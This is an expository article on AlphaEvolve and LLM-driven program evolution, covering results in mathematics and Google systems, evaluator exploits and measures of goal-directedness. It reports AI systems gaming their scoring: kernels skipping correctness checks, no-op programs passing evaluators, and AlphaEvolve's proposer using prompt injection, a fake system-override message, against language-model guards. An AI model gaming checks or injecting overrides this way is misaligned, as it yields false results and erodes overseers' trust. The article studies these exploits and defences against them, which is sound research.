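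Numerical methods of this kind produce weights such as 0.4998, which satisfy the equations only approximately. A small error doesn't show that an exact solution exists nearby, because some tensors can be approximated arbitrarily closely with fewer multiplications than any exact method needs. The evaluator therefore rounded every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before checking the equations. Products of three such numbers are multiples of one eighth, so a computer can add them up without error. If all 4,096 equations hold after rounding, the method is exact.

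The researchers also asked in the prompt for solutions close to whole numbers. In line with that request, the evolved program penalises weights that are not close to whole numbers. The program works by minimising its own measure of error, which was inside the marked code, so the search could rewrite it and did. The scoring rule, which rewarded a low r, was outside the markers and stayed the same.

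AlphaEvolve reached r = 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The method also works for real matrices, but it uses complex weights. Across the 54 matrix sizes that Novikov and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known number for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short for two. For two 3 × 3 matrices, it found nothing better than 23, which dates from 1976.

### What others have found since

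The result needs a careful description, because 48 multiplications were already possible in 1968. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points to a trick by Shmuel Winograd, which rests on the identity

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2.$$

The last two products each depend on only one of the matrices, so one can calculate them once per row or column and reuse them. That takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. But the identity assumes that x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrix blocks, so the method does not work recursively. Novikov and colleagues exclude such methods in a footnote. Their claim is about tensor decompositions, for which the best count since Strassen had been 49, except in arithmetic modulo 2, where an earlier Google DeepMind system had reached 47.

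Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers by applying a change of coordinates that turns one valid decomposition into another of the same rank. Their version has only rational weights and works in any number system in which one can divide by 2. They note in a footnote that an earlier publication had announced a similar result, which leaves some doubt about whether AlphaEvolve was first.

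Their version needed 315 operations besides the multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 204. The best version with 49 multiplications needs 156, so removing one multiplication adds 48 quicker operations. The saving in multiplications grows with each level of recursion. For matrices with 4,096 rows, six levels of the new method use about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. If one counts all operations and compares only the leading terms of the two formulas, the new method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than 20 million rows. Versions that first convert the matrices to a more convenient form lower this threshold to a few thousand rows.

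The number of operations grows as n^2.7925 with the new method and as n^2.8074 with Strassen's. Neither is a theoretical record. Other methods had reached 2.371177 by 2026, according to the preprint *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (Sun, 2026), but they are far too cumbersome for ordinary use. The preprint's main theorem is that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 2.

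The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue of such methods, still lists 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications for the 4 × 4 case. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists reaching 47 as an unsolved problem and adds that few people believe 48 is the minimum.

### The record on open problems

Besides matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. They report that it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement concerned the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

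The later study of 67 problems by Georgiev and colleagues is more informative because they set out to publish every result, including those from brief attempts and failures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports 23 small improvements and 36 matches, which leaves eight problems on which AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known result. A match can mean that no better answer exists, and some of the problems already had known solutions.

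Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the study's four authors, told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The four researchers needed a day or two for each, often in fields outside their own. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. For one of the easier problems, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars in model calls.

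In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported five new bounds on *Ramsey numbers*. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every network of n points contains either r points that are all linked to one another or s points with no links between them. A single network of 60 points with neither pattern shows that the number is at least 61, so the problem suits a method that looks for examples. Znews, a Vietnamese news site, lists the changes in the lower bounds:

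| Ramsey number | Old bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| R(3, 13) | 60 | 61 |
| R(3, 18) | 99 | 100 |
| R(4, 13) | 138 | 139 |
| R(4, 14) | 147 | 148 |
| R(4, 15) | 158 | 159 |

Each bound rose by only one, but the old ones had stood for six to 20 years. The researchers ran AlphaEvolve on 28 Ramsey numbers in all. They sorted the evolved search programs into four families, some starting from random networks and others from algebraic constructions.

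The mathematicians in the hypercube example at the end of the previous section had first used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of permutations with a high value of a quantity called the d-invariant. According to Quanta Magazine, an overnight run produced about 50 lines of Python. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the mathematicians, noticed that when the number of permuted items was a power of two, the program shrank to about five lines. The group analysed those lines and discovered that the permutations between each pair formed a huge hypercube, although the evaluator had scored only the d-invariant.

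### Programs in production at Google

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processing power is still free, which leaves that power stranded. Assigning jobs is a version of the bin packing problem from the previous section, except that each item has two sizes, its memory and processing requirements.

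Novikov and colleagues evolved the function that ranks machines for a new job, starting from the rule that Google was already using. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine the score

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and prefers the highest. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, it would take half of each, which gives a score of −3. On a machine with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free, the score is about −4.9. The rule prefers the first machine, where the job uses up both resources at the same rate. The second would be left with 2 cores and 56 gigabytes, so later jobs might use up the cores while much of the memory lay idle. Between two equally balanced machines, the rule prefers the one with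 more room.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's machines. Before deployment, the researchers tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. Borg first decides which machines are available and able to run a job, and the rule only influences their ranking, so a bad rule could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine unable to run it. The researchers preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning partly because the rule is a few lines of code that engineers can read and debug.

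Measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources. It had been in production for more than a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

In a second case, the researchers used AlphaEvolve to tune a *kernel*, a small, heavily used program for a particular chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile size, using measured running time on real chips as the score. The researchers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave the search half of them and tested the result on the other half. The search could change only the tiling, not the calculation, so a poor rule could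 slow the kernel but could not make its results wrong.

With the evolved rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose programs, so it has slightly sped up the training of the model it runs on. A later section discusses whether this poses a risk. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each round of this feedback takes months.

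When the search can change the calculation itself, the results need more thorough checks. AlphaEvolve also edited the compiler-generated code of a kernel for attention, the central operation in most language models, and sped up the kernel by 32%. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. In another case, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, and the chip designers verified the change. Other design software later found the same simplification independently, so its practical value was small.

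In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for faster programs for fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A faster program is worthless if it gives wrong answers or weakens the encryption, so their evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran each candidate and compared the decrypted results with the correct ones. It also rejected settings below a standard level of security. For one of the two encryption schemes, it used a hidden set of test cases. The evaluator scored only the candidates that passed, based on their speed on real chips.

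Within 24 hours, on 100 chips, the search cut the time for a central operation of one scheme from 10 to 4 milliseconds. The largest gain came from deleting an unnecessary conversion to 8-bit integers. A programmer still reviews the best candidate before adding it to the library, because checking automatically that two such programs always behave identically is an unsolved problem.

### One year on

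Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, a review published in May 2026, describes uses from physics to electricity grids. The grid result comes from simulations. Kohli and Vahdat, in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, mention better correction of DNA sequencing errors, more accurate disaster predictions, and work for Google Cloud customers on drug discovery and warehouse design.

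News reports on the review give some figures. According to DigitalToday reporter Jinju Hong, errors in detecting DNA variants fell by 30%. Blockchain News reports that AlphaEvolve reduced unnecessary writing of data in Google's Spanner database by 20%, and that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. These are successes that Google chose to publish, and unlike the study of 67 problems, they come without a count of failed attempts, so it is hard to tell from them how often a new user can expect a gain.

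Google DeepMind at first gave only selected academic users and partners access to AlphaEvolve, which became generally available in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to bring code that already works and their own measures of improvement. It advises against using AlphaEvolve to write a program from a description in plain language. It also says that exact methods will probably do better on problems where they exist, such as linear programming.

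### Where AlphaEvolve does not help

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. Many problems in mathematics and computing have one, but in the natural sciences only some experiments can be simulated or automated. AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that depend on manual experiments, however good the proposer is.

A suitable score is also hard to design. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues found that a smoother score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs. Some scoring rules drew the search towards trivial solutions, and others had loopholes (see the next section).

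AlphaEvolve fails on some problems even when it has a good score to optimize. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it excels at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but were missed because the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too long to work out. They write that it is "likely not the right tool to use" where progress requires a deep new insight. They suggest that mathematicians could run AlphaEvolve on large collections of conjectured inequalities and label the ones it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard", to help them decide where to direct their own efforts.

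## Fixed evaluators and how the search exploits them

A search loop optimises the score that its evaluator computes. A high-scoring program may not solve the problem the evaluator's author had in mind, and a program that does solve it may still fail in practice. The search scored Google's scheduling rule in a simulator, but the rule was meant to leave less computing capacity stranded when assigning jobs in real data centres, so the researchers also tested it on workloads that the search had not used.

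An *evaluator exploit* is a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without solving the intended problem. Many researchers call this *reward hacking*. It can happen even when the scoring rule is fixed, because the search can still find a candidate that the rule scores incorrectly. The rule will keep giving that candidate the wrong score until people intervene.

A candidate can also score well without solving the intended problem even when every score is correct. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The prompt asked for tilings of n × n grids for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. The search found optimal tilings for those values, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. In another experiment, on sums and products of numbers modulo a prime, a candidate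 slightly beat a known growth rate for primes around one billion. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the small sizes they had tested and would not matter for the much larger primes that the question concerns.

### A checker with holes

Suppose that candidates in the spacing puzzle return the set of numbers itself, and that someone writes this evaluator:

```python
def score(numbers):
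    for x in numbers:
        for y in numbers:
            if x < y and any(x + y == 2 * z for z in numbers):
                return 0      # z lies halfway between x and y
    return len(numbers)
```

The evaluator correctly returns 5 for 1, 2, 4, 8, 9. For a list of a thousand 1s it returns 1,000, because no number in the list is smaller than another, so the test for a halfway number never runs. The evaluator's author assumed the input would be a set, which has no repeats, but the code accepts a list.

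Counting only distinct numbers fixes this problem, but the code still does not check that the numbers are at most 9. A candidate can therefore earn any score by returning enough powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on), because no power of two lies halfway between two others. If the code checks the range, a candidate can still do the same with 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ and so on. A score of 5 means what the author intended only if the code also checks that the numbers are whole.

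Even then, the evaluator works correctly only if the candidate returns an ordinary list. Python lets a programmer define an object that behaves like a list but reports a false length, so a candidate can change what the evaluator's operations do without changing its code. Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's candidates sometimes return an unexpected type of object that causes the evaluation function to give an undeserved high score.

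### What "machine-checkable" guarantees

People call a problem machine-checkable when code can grade the answers, but the strength of the guarantee depends on the kind of evaluator:

| Evaluator | What a good score establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | The object has every property that the code tests | Properties that nobody thought to test |
| Numerical approximation | The property holds up to rounding or sampling error | Whether an exact solution exists nearby |
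| Simulator | The program did well in the simulated cases | Whether the real system behaves in the same way |
| Timing benchmark | The program finished this fast on this machine | Whether it did the work, and its speed elsewhere |
| Language-model judge | The judge gave this verdict on this text | Whether the verdict is right |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement captures the intended problem |

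A theorem can sometimes turn an approximate check into an exact one. In the search for kissing numbers, the computer stores the positions of the spheres as rounded decimals, so spheres that should just touch may overlap very slightly. Georgiev and colleagues accepted arrangements whose total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, because simple mathematical results then guarantee that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Without such a result, a tiny error suggests that an exact solution exists but doesn't prove it. For a problem about spherical designs, which are sets of points that represent a whole sphere evenly, they accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ and call the results high-precision candidates that still need a proof.

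A timing benchmark needs a separate check of the output, as in the encryption work. Without one, a matrix multiplication program could get the best time by returning immediately without multiplying anything.

### Exploits before language models

Evolutionary searches exploited their evaluators long before language models wrote the mutations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, as a sequel to a 2020 collection on digital evolution by Joel Lehman and others. The older collection includes GenProg, a system that repairs software by making random edits. Its tests for a faulty sorting program checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg passed them by making the program return an empty list. In another experiment, the score measured how far a program's output differed from the correct output, which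 was stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its competitors. In a third case, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed the fast ones. The population evolved organisms that did not replicate when they received the test environment's inputs.

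### Leaky verifiers in mathematics

Terence Tao (2025) writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in verification code. The post is about a study of 67 problems that he wrote with Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and Wagner. The paper calls evaluators with such exploits leaky verifiers and describes several in enough detail to follow what went wrong.

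The first case was also the project's first problem, which asked for a function that makes a certain integral as large as possible relative to the function's overall size. A computer usually estimates an integral from the function's values at finitely many points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and every run eventually produced a highly irregular one that exploited the estimation method to get an impossibly high score. The four mathematicians say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose integrals a computer can calculate as finite sums. They did not return to this problem, but AlphaEvolve improved the previous bounds on several related problems under the same restriction.

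Another problem, due to Paul Erdős, asks whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. The mathematicians wanted a counterexample. Computed distances are rarely exactly equal, so their first evaluator counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. According to Tao, AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the points in almost the same location, which made their distances close enough to count as equal.

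The repaired evaluator scales the polygon to a fixed size and divides each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. The square is needed because if a few corners lie a small distance ε apart on a short line, their distances from a faraway corner directly to the side of the line differ by only about ε². Dividing by ε² cancels the benefit of squeezing the corners together. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every corner has four.

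An experiment on triangles in networks failed in a less obvious way. The aim was to find the fewest triangles a network can have if it contains a given share of all possible links. Each candidate returned 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's share of triangles against its share of links, joined the points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, which the search had to minimise.

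But the true minimum is a curve made of arcs that bulge upwards. A straight line between two points on an arc runs below it, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve chose its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its area came out smaller than the proven minimum. The mathematicians noticed because Alexander Razborov had already solved the problem.

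The repair uses the fact that a small increase in the share of links raises the minimum share of triangles by at most three times as much. The new evaluator draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right, then measures the area below all these lines. This area is never smaller than the true one, so a candidate can't improve its score by leaving gaps between its points. With the new evaluator, the search converged to the correct curve.

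### Exploits in research on computer systems

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for evolving GPU kernels that the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2025. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch code, but outsiders tried and failed to confirm these figures. Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the correctness test.

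Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator that let some kernels skip the correctness check. This type of flaw can arise if the evaluator computes the right answer first and then gives the candidate a block of memory that still contains it. A kernel that does nothing then appears to return the right answer very quickly. Sakana said it had strengthened the evaluation and would revise its claims, according to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*.

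*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of evolved programs for computer systems, reports two further cases. In one task, the program had to balance the load of a *mixture-of-experts* model, a language model made up of many subnetworks called experts. The search scored well on balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which left hardly any load to balance. In a task with several cooperating agents, some candidates bypassed one stage of the evaluation and scored well without doing the whole job.

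*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open counterpart of AlphaEvolve. A language model stores intermediate results from text it has already processed, and the evolved program had to decide which to keep when memory ran short. One mutation produced a no-op that in effect skipped the task. The evaluator accepted it because it did not check that the number of stored items matched the memory budget. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and reran the tests. Later, at iteration 1,264 of another run, the search produced a program that broke a different rule the evaluator did not enforce, so the researchers reported the program from iteration 1,073 instead.

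They also found that OpenEvolve does not enforce the markers around the evolving code when the model replies with edits, so an edit could change lines the user meant to protect. The default prompt doesn't mention the markers either.

Once a candidate program contains an exploit, selection spreads it. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined the evaluators of five tasks and found that three accept programs that skip most of the work. In the worst run of a task about scheduling database transactions, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all contained the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that the exploit produces. A selection rule like FunSearch's, which strongly favours the highest scores, would spread an exploit as fast as a real improvement.

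In another of the five tasks, the program plans how to send data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible. The simulator calculated the cost from the connection data in the submitted plan instead of from the real network, so a plan with false data was scored at a fraction of its true cost. Running the program again gives the same wrong cost, and the error shows only when the plan is compared with the original network. For one search method, removing such a plan lowered the reported result from 1.08 to 1.05, so a reader could easily have mistaken the exploit for a modest improvement. A later section discusses a study of quantum codes that also had inflated scores.

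### When the evaluator contains a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two games in which evolved programs could send questions to a cheap language model while they ran. In the first, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay for the function's value at a point, or pay more to ask a simple question of a model that had been given the function and instructed never to reveal it. Early programs asked whether the function was periodic or a polynomial. Later ones phrased their questions so that the model sometimes revealed the formula in its reply, for example by saying that it is straightforward to decide whether 1/(x+6) is periodic. From then on, the best programs were those that extracted the formula fastest.

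The researchers then limited the model to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". That stopped this kind of leak, but the cheap model often got difficult questions wrong, so the programs had to work with unreliable information.

The second game was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third answers truthfully only if the question is about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the program can ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens one. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

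Within minutes, the search found a strategy that should win $110 every time by asking nested questions, such as whether a guard would say "yes" if asked where the prize was. But it earned only $83 on average, because the cheap models playing the guards misinterpreted the questions. The proposer's reasoning included this diagnosis and the conclusion that the strategy's logic was sound. Clearer wording raised the average to $94.

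The proposer then suggested *prompt injection*, which means inserting text that overrides a model's instructions, and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The final program sent the guard a fake system override announcement and ordered it to answer truthfully. This bypassed the puzzle and won $110 every time, a perfect score. The program that solved the puzzle had scored $83.

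### What an exploit shows

One can argue from these cases that the system pursues the score. The flaws range from rounding errors to a badly drawn graph and a model that was easy to fool, but the candidates that exploit them all score well. The candidates also match the evaluator in their details. For example, the polygon's points moved together because the evaluator tolerated small differences, and the search stopped producing such polygons when the mathematicians removed the benefit. A system trying to raise the score would have had a reason to exploit that tolerance, unlike one trying to solve the intended problem.

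The reply is that blind variation and selection also produce exploits. GenProg made random edits that contained no information about its tests. Most of them broke the program, but one made it return an empty list, which the evaluator scored highly. Nothing in the system had to represent the score or the flaw in the evaluator. On this view, an exploit shows what the evaluator rewards but is not evidence of what any part of the system is trying to achieve.

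Both sides can accept that the whole loop tends towards high scores. The next section discusses whether this tendency should be called a goal. The exploits raise a narrower question of whether the proposer writes an exploit because it will raise the score, or writes many programs and the loop keeps the exploit.

Whether the proposer cheats knowingly can differ from case to case. In the triangle experiment, the mathematicians asked for 100 lists of numbers without naming the problem, and they deliberately left out what the numbers were for. The proposer could not knowingly cheat on a problem it had not been given, and it had been told only to achieve a high score. In the OpenEvolve case, a model that had never been told about the markers could break the rule unintentionally.

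The guard puzzle is different because the proposer wrote down its reasoning. It identified the cause of the missing money, named a technique for getting round the rules and produced a program that used it. "Random variation" describes this poorly. The evidence is limited, since the paper includes only selected excerpts and no count of how many candidates came with such reasoning. A model's written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced its answer. And the calls were separate, so any insight could reach later rounds only through the stored programs and their comments. Still, at least some of the proposals in this case depended on information about how the score was produced.

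Experiments could provide stronger evidence than excerpts. Researchers could tell the proposer in its prompt about a flaw that the evaluator doesn't have. If candidate programs then included code to exploit this flaw, the description must have guided the proposer, because selection would never have rewarded that code. Researchers could also count exploits in the proposer's first drafts, before selection has had any effect, both with and without access to the evaluator's code and scores. If the rate is the same, the proposer is not using that information to write exploits, even if the loop ends up with many of them.

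Some evidence of this kind comes from outside evolutionary search. The blog post *reward hacking* reports that when about 80 open models were given hard Python problems, reasoning models cheated far more than others. This suggests that the proposer matters and that cheating doesn't require selection within a search. But reasoning models are also trained differently, often with rewards for passing tests, so they may have learned to cheat during training. *Let the Barbarians In* found that exploits become more frequent and more subtle when a model can rewrite a whole file instead of making limited edits. That result fits either explanation, because a model that can change more of the program has more ways to exploit a flaw, whether it looks for one deliberately or finds it by chance.

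### Defences and what they leave open

**Exact arithmetic** removes exploits that depend on rounding, but it makes evaluation slower. For one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used ordinary decimals with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. Exact arithmetic can also narrow the search. To count exactly how often a set of lines passes through a set of points, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, which excludes some arrangements. Exact arithmetic would not have helped with the list of a thousand 1s, where the problem was a missing condition.

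**Conservative scoring** gives a candidate credit only for what the evaluator can establish. The aim of the moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that fits round a corner in a corridor. A candidate describes the sofa's path as a series of positions, and if the evaluator checked only those, the sofa could pass through the wall between two of them. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout. In a three-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve's sofa has an estimated volume of 1.84 and a guaranteed volume of at least 1.81. Even the guaranteed volume is larger than those of the two earlier designs, about 1.74 and 1.77. The method requires someone to work out a valid bound, and if the bound is too cautious, the search may discard good candidates.

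A related precaution is to limit what a candidate can do. FunSearch's skeleton built a valid cap set from any priority function that ran properly, so the evaluator could not mistakenly accept an invalid set. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends restricting edits for the same reason and, if the model rewrites whole files, removing code that doesn't need to evolve. These limits make the evaluator harder to exploit, but they also prevent the search from finding solutions that require changes to the protected parts.

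**Held-out tests** contain cases that were not used in the search. They can reveal a program that has memorised the expected answers or works only on the evaluator's cases. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures reward hacking in thousands of runs by comparing an agent's scores on the tasks it can see with its scores on a held-out set. But new cases do not help if the same flawed evaluator scores them. The cloud planner with false connection data would look just as cheap on new networks if the same simulator calculated the bill.

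**Proof checking** gives the firmest guarantee, since a program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. In the Kakeya experiments, proof checking came after the search and worked only for the simpler proofs. A later section describes teams of agents whose proofs Lean checks as they work. Proof checking doesn't establish that the formal statement is the one people wanted. If the statement didn't exclude repeated numbers, for example, the thousand 1s would have a valid proof. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) hold that a mathematical result found by AI needs either a computer-checkable proof or an expert who vouches for it.

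**Review by another model** can cover more candidates than people can. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, in which a second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation. Candidates it judges to be exploits cannot become parents, which keeps the exploits from spreading. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built for AlphaEvolve, an agent checks the user's setup for known kinds of loophole before the search begins. Both checks depend on the reviewing model's judgement, and the guard puzzle shows that a search can find ways to manipulate a model whose answers affect the score. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, compares model judges with held-out tests, detection of edits to test files, and human review. It concludes that the best choice depends on whether the aim is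 to limit the damage or to find every case.

Human review found the flaws in Sakana's kernels and in the experiment on triangles, but reviewers can't read every program a search produces. Bäuerle and colleagues write that a single AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Reviewers tend to look closely when a score is impossibly good, but on an open problem they may not know which scores are impossible.

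An unexpected score can also mean that the reviewers are wrong. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to test what they believed was the exact range of constants for which an inequality about polynomials holds. The search failed to rule out some values outside that range, but the evaluator was not at fault. The mathematicians had overlooked a consequence of requiring the polynomial's roots to add up to zero. They corrected their conjecture, and another mathematician later proved the new inequalities.

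## What goal-directedness means, tested on the search loop

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a tendency to bring about a particular outcome explains a system's behaviour. A search loop tends to produce high scores, even by exploiting flaws in its evaluator. But rivers also tend to reach the sea, and researchers disagree about what more a system needs to count as pursuing a goal. Some look only at behaviour, while others ask what the system would do if circumstances changed, or which algorithm it runs.

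Goal-directedness differs from capability, generality, autonomy and planning horizon, though it is easily confused with them. Capability is how well a system can perform. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures goal-directedness by how fully a model uses its capabilities on the goal it has been given, so a weak model that uses all its ability can be more goal-directed than a strong one that uses only part of it. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. AlphaEvolve can handle far more tasks than a thermostat, but during a run it still works towards one scoring rule. Autonomy is how long a system runs without human help. A nightly backup script can run for years without help, yet it copies the same files whether or not the copies are useful. Planning horizon is how far ahead a system works out the consequences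 of its choices. FunSearch's selection rule used only scores already in the database and didn't look ahead, but the scores still rose.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals, rather than from its mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains that, on this view, we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what it will do.

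Treating the search loop as having a goal is very useful for predicting what it will do. Predicting a run of the spacing puzzle from the mechanism would mean following every prompt, random draw and reply, which amounts to running it. Someone who knows only that the loop moves towards high scores can predict that it will probably reach a set of five, and that it will sooner or later return a long list of 1s if the evaluator allows repeats. They can't predict how long this will take, and they have to allow for the loop's limited competence, since only 4 of FunSearch's 140 cap set runs reached 512.

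The goal of raising the score is much less useful for predicting the replies of FunSearch's proposer. It is more accurate to expect a plausible next version of the function it is given. The best score can rise at most 256 times between the starting function's 256 vectors and the record of 512, while the searches took on the order of a million samples, so very few samples could have raised it. The goal is more useful for predicting AlphaEvolve's proposer. In the guard puzzle, it worked out why the program was losing money and suggested a way round the rules, which would have been less surprising to someone who expected it to aim for the score.

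Thinking in terms of goals helps predict what some evolved programs will do, but not others. Google's scheduling rule is a one-line formula, so we can predict its output exactly by calculating it, and assuming a goal adds nothing to the prediction. But nobody can follow by hand a program that searches through millions of objects in 100 seconds. It is easier to assume that its goal is to find good objects, and predict that it will return one of the best it found.

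How useful a goal is therefore depends partly on what else the observer knows. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and suggest studying how it emerges in simulations of several interacting agents. Their objection is weaker for the loop than for the model, because people wrote the loop's objective as code, so an observer doesn't have to guess which goal to test.

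### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a formula. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The goal takes the form of a *utility function* U, which assigns a number to each outcome:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^*\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi^*(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

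Here π is the system's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses each option. The sum runs over its decisions D, Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and |D| is the number of options. The set Π_U contains possible predictions. For every average utility that a system could reach, it includes the most random policy that reaches it. This covers every level of competence and assumes as little as possible about anything else. For a single decision, these policies have the form

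$$\pi_\beta(d)=\frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta U(d')}}$$

where β is the strength of the preference for better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it settles on the best option. FunSearch draws programs from its database with the same formula, using the stored score as U and 1/T as β.

Suppose a chooser has eight possible edits to a program. One is the best and has utility 1, and the others have utility 0. The chooser picks the best edit with probability 0.65 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The formula for π_β matches these probabilities exactly when e^β = 13, because 13/(13 + 7) = 0.65. With logarithms to base 2, the average log-probability of this prediction is

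$$0.65\log_2 0.65+7\times 0.05\log_2 0.05\approx -1.92$$

A random guess gives log₂(1/8) = −3. The difference, 3 − 1.92, is about 1.08 bits, out of a possible 3. MacDermott and colleagues interpret such a difference as evidence for the goal over pure chance. Here, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by a geometric average of 2^1.08, or about 2.1.

Other choosers show what the measure responds to:

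| How the chooser picks among the eight edits | Bits |
|---|---|
| All equally often | 0 |
| Best edit 65% of the time, the others 5% each | 1.08 |
| Best edit 65% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong one | 1.08 |
| Always the best edit | 3 |
| Never the best edit, the others equally often | 0.19 |

A chooser that habitually makes the same mistake is more predictable, but knowing the goal doesn't help predict the mistake, so the value stays at 1.08. Avoiding the best edit also counts as goal-directedness, because the measure doesn't distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it. The value for avoidance is small here because random choices also miss the best edit most of the time.

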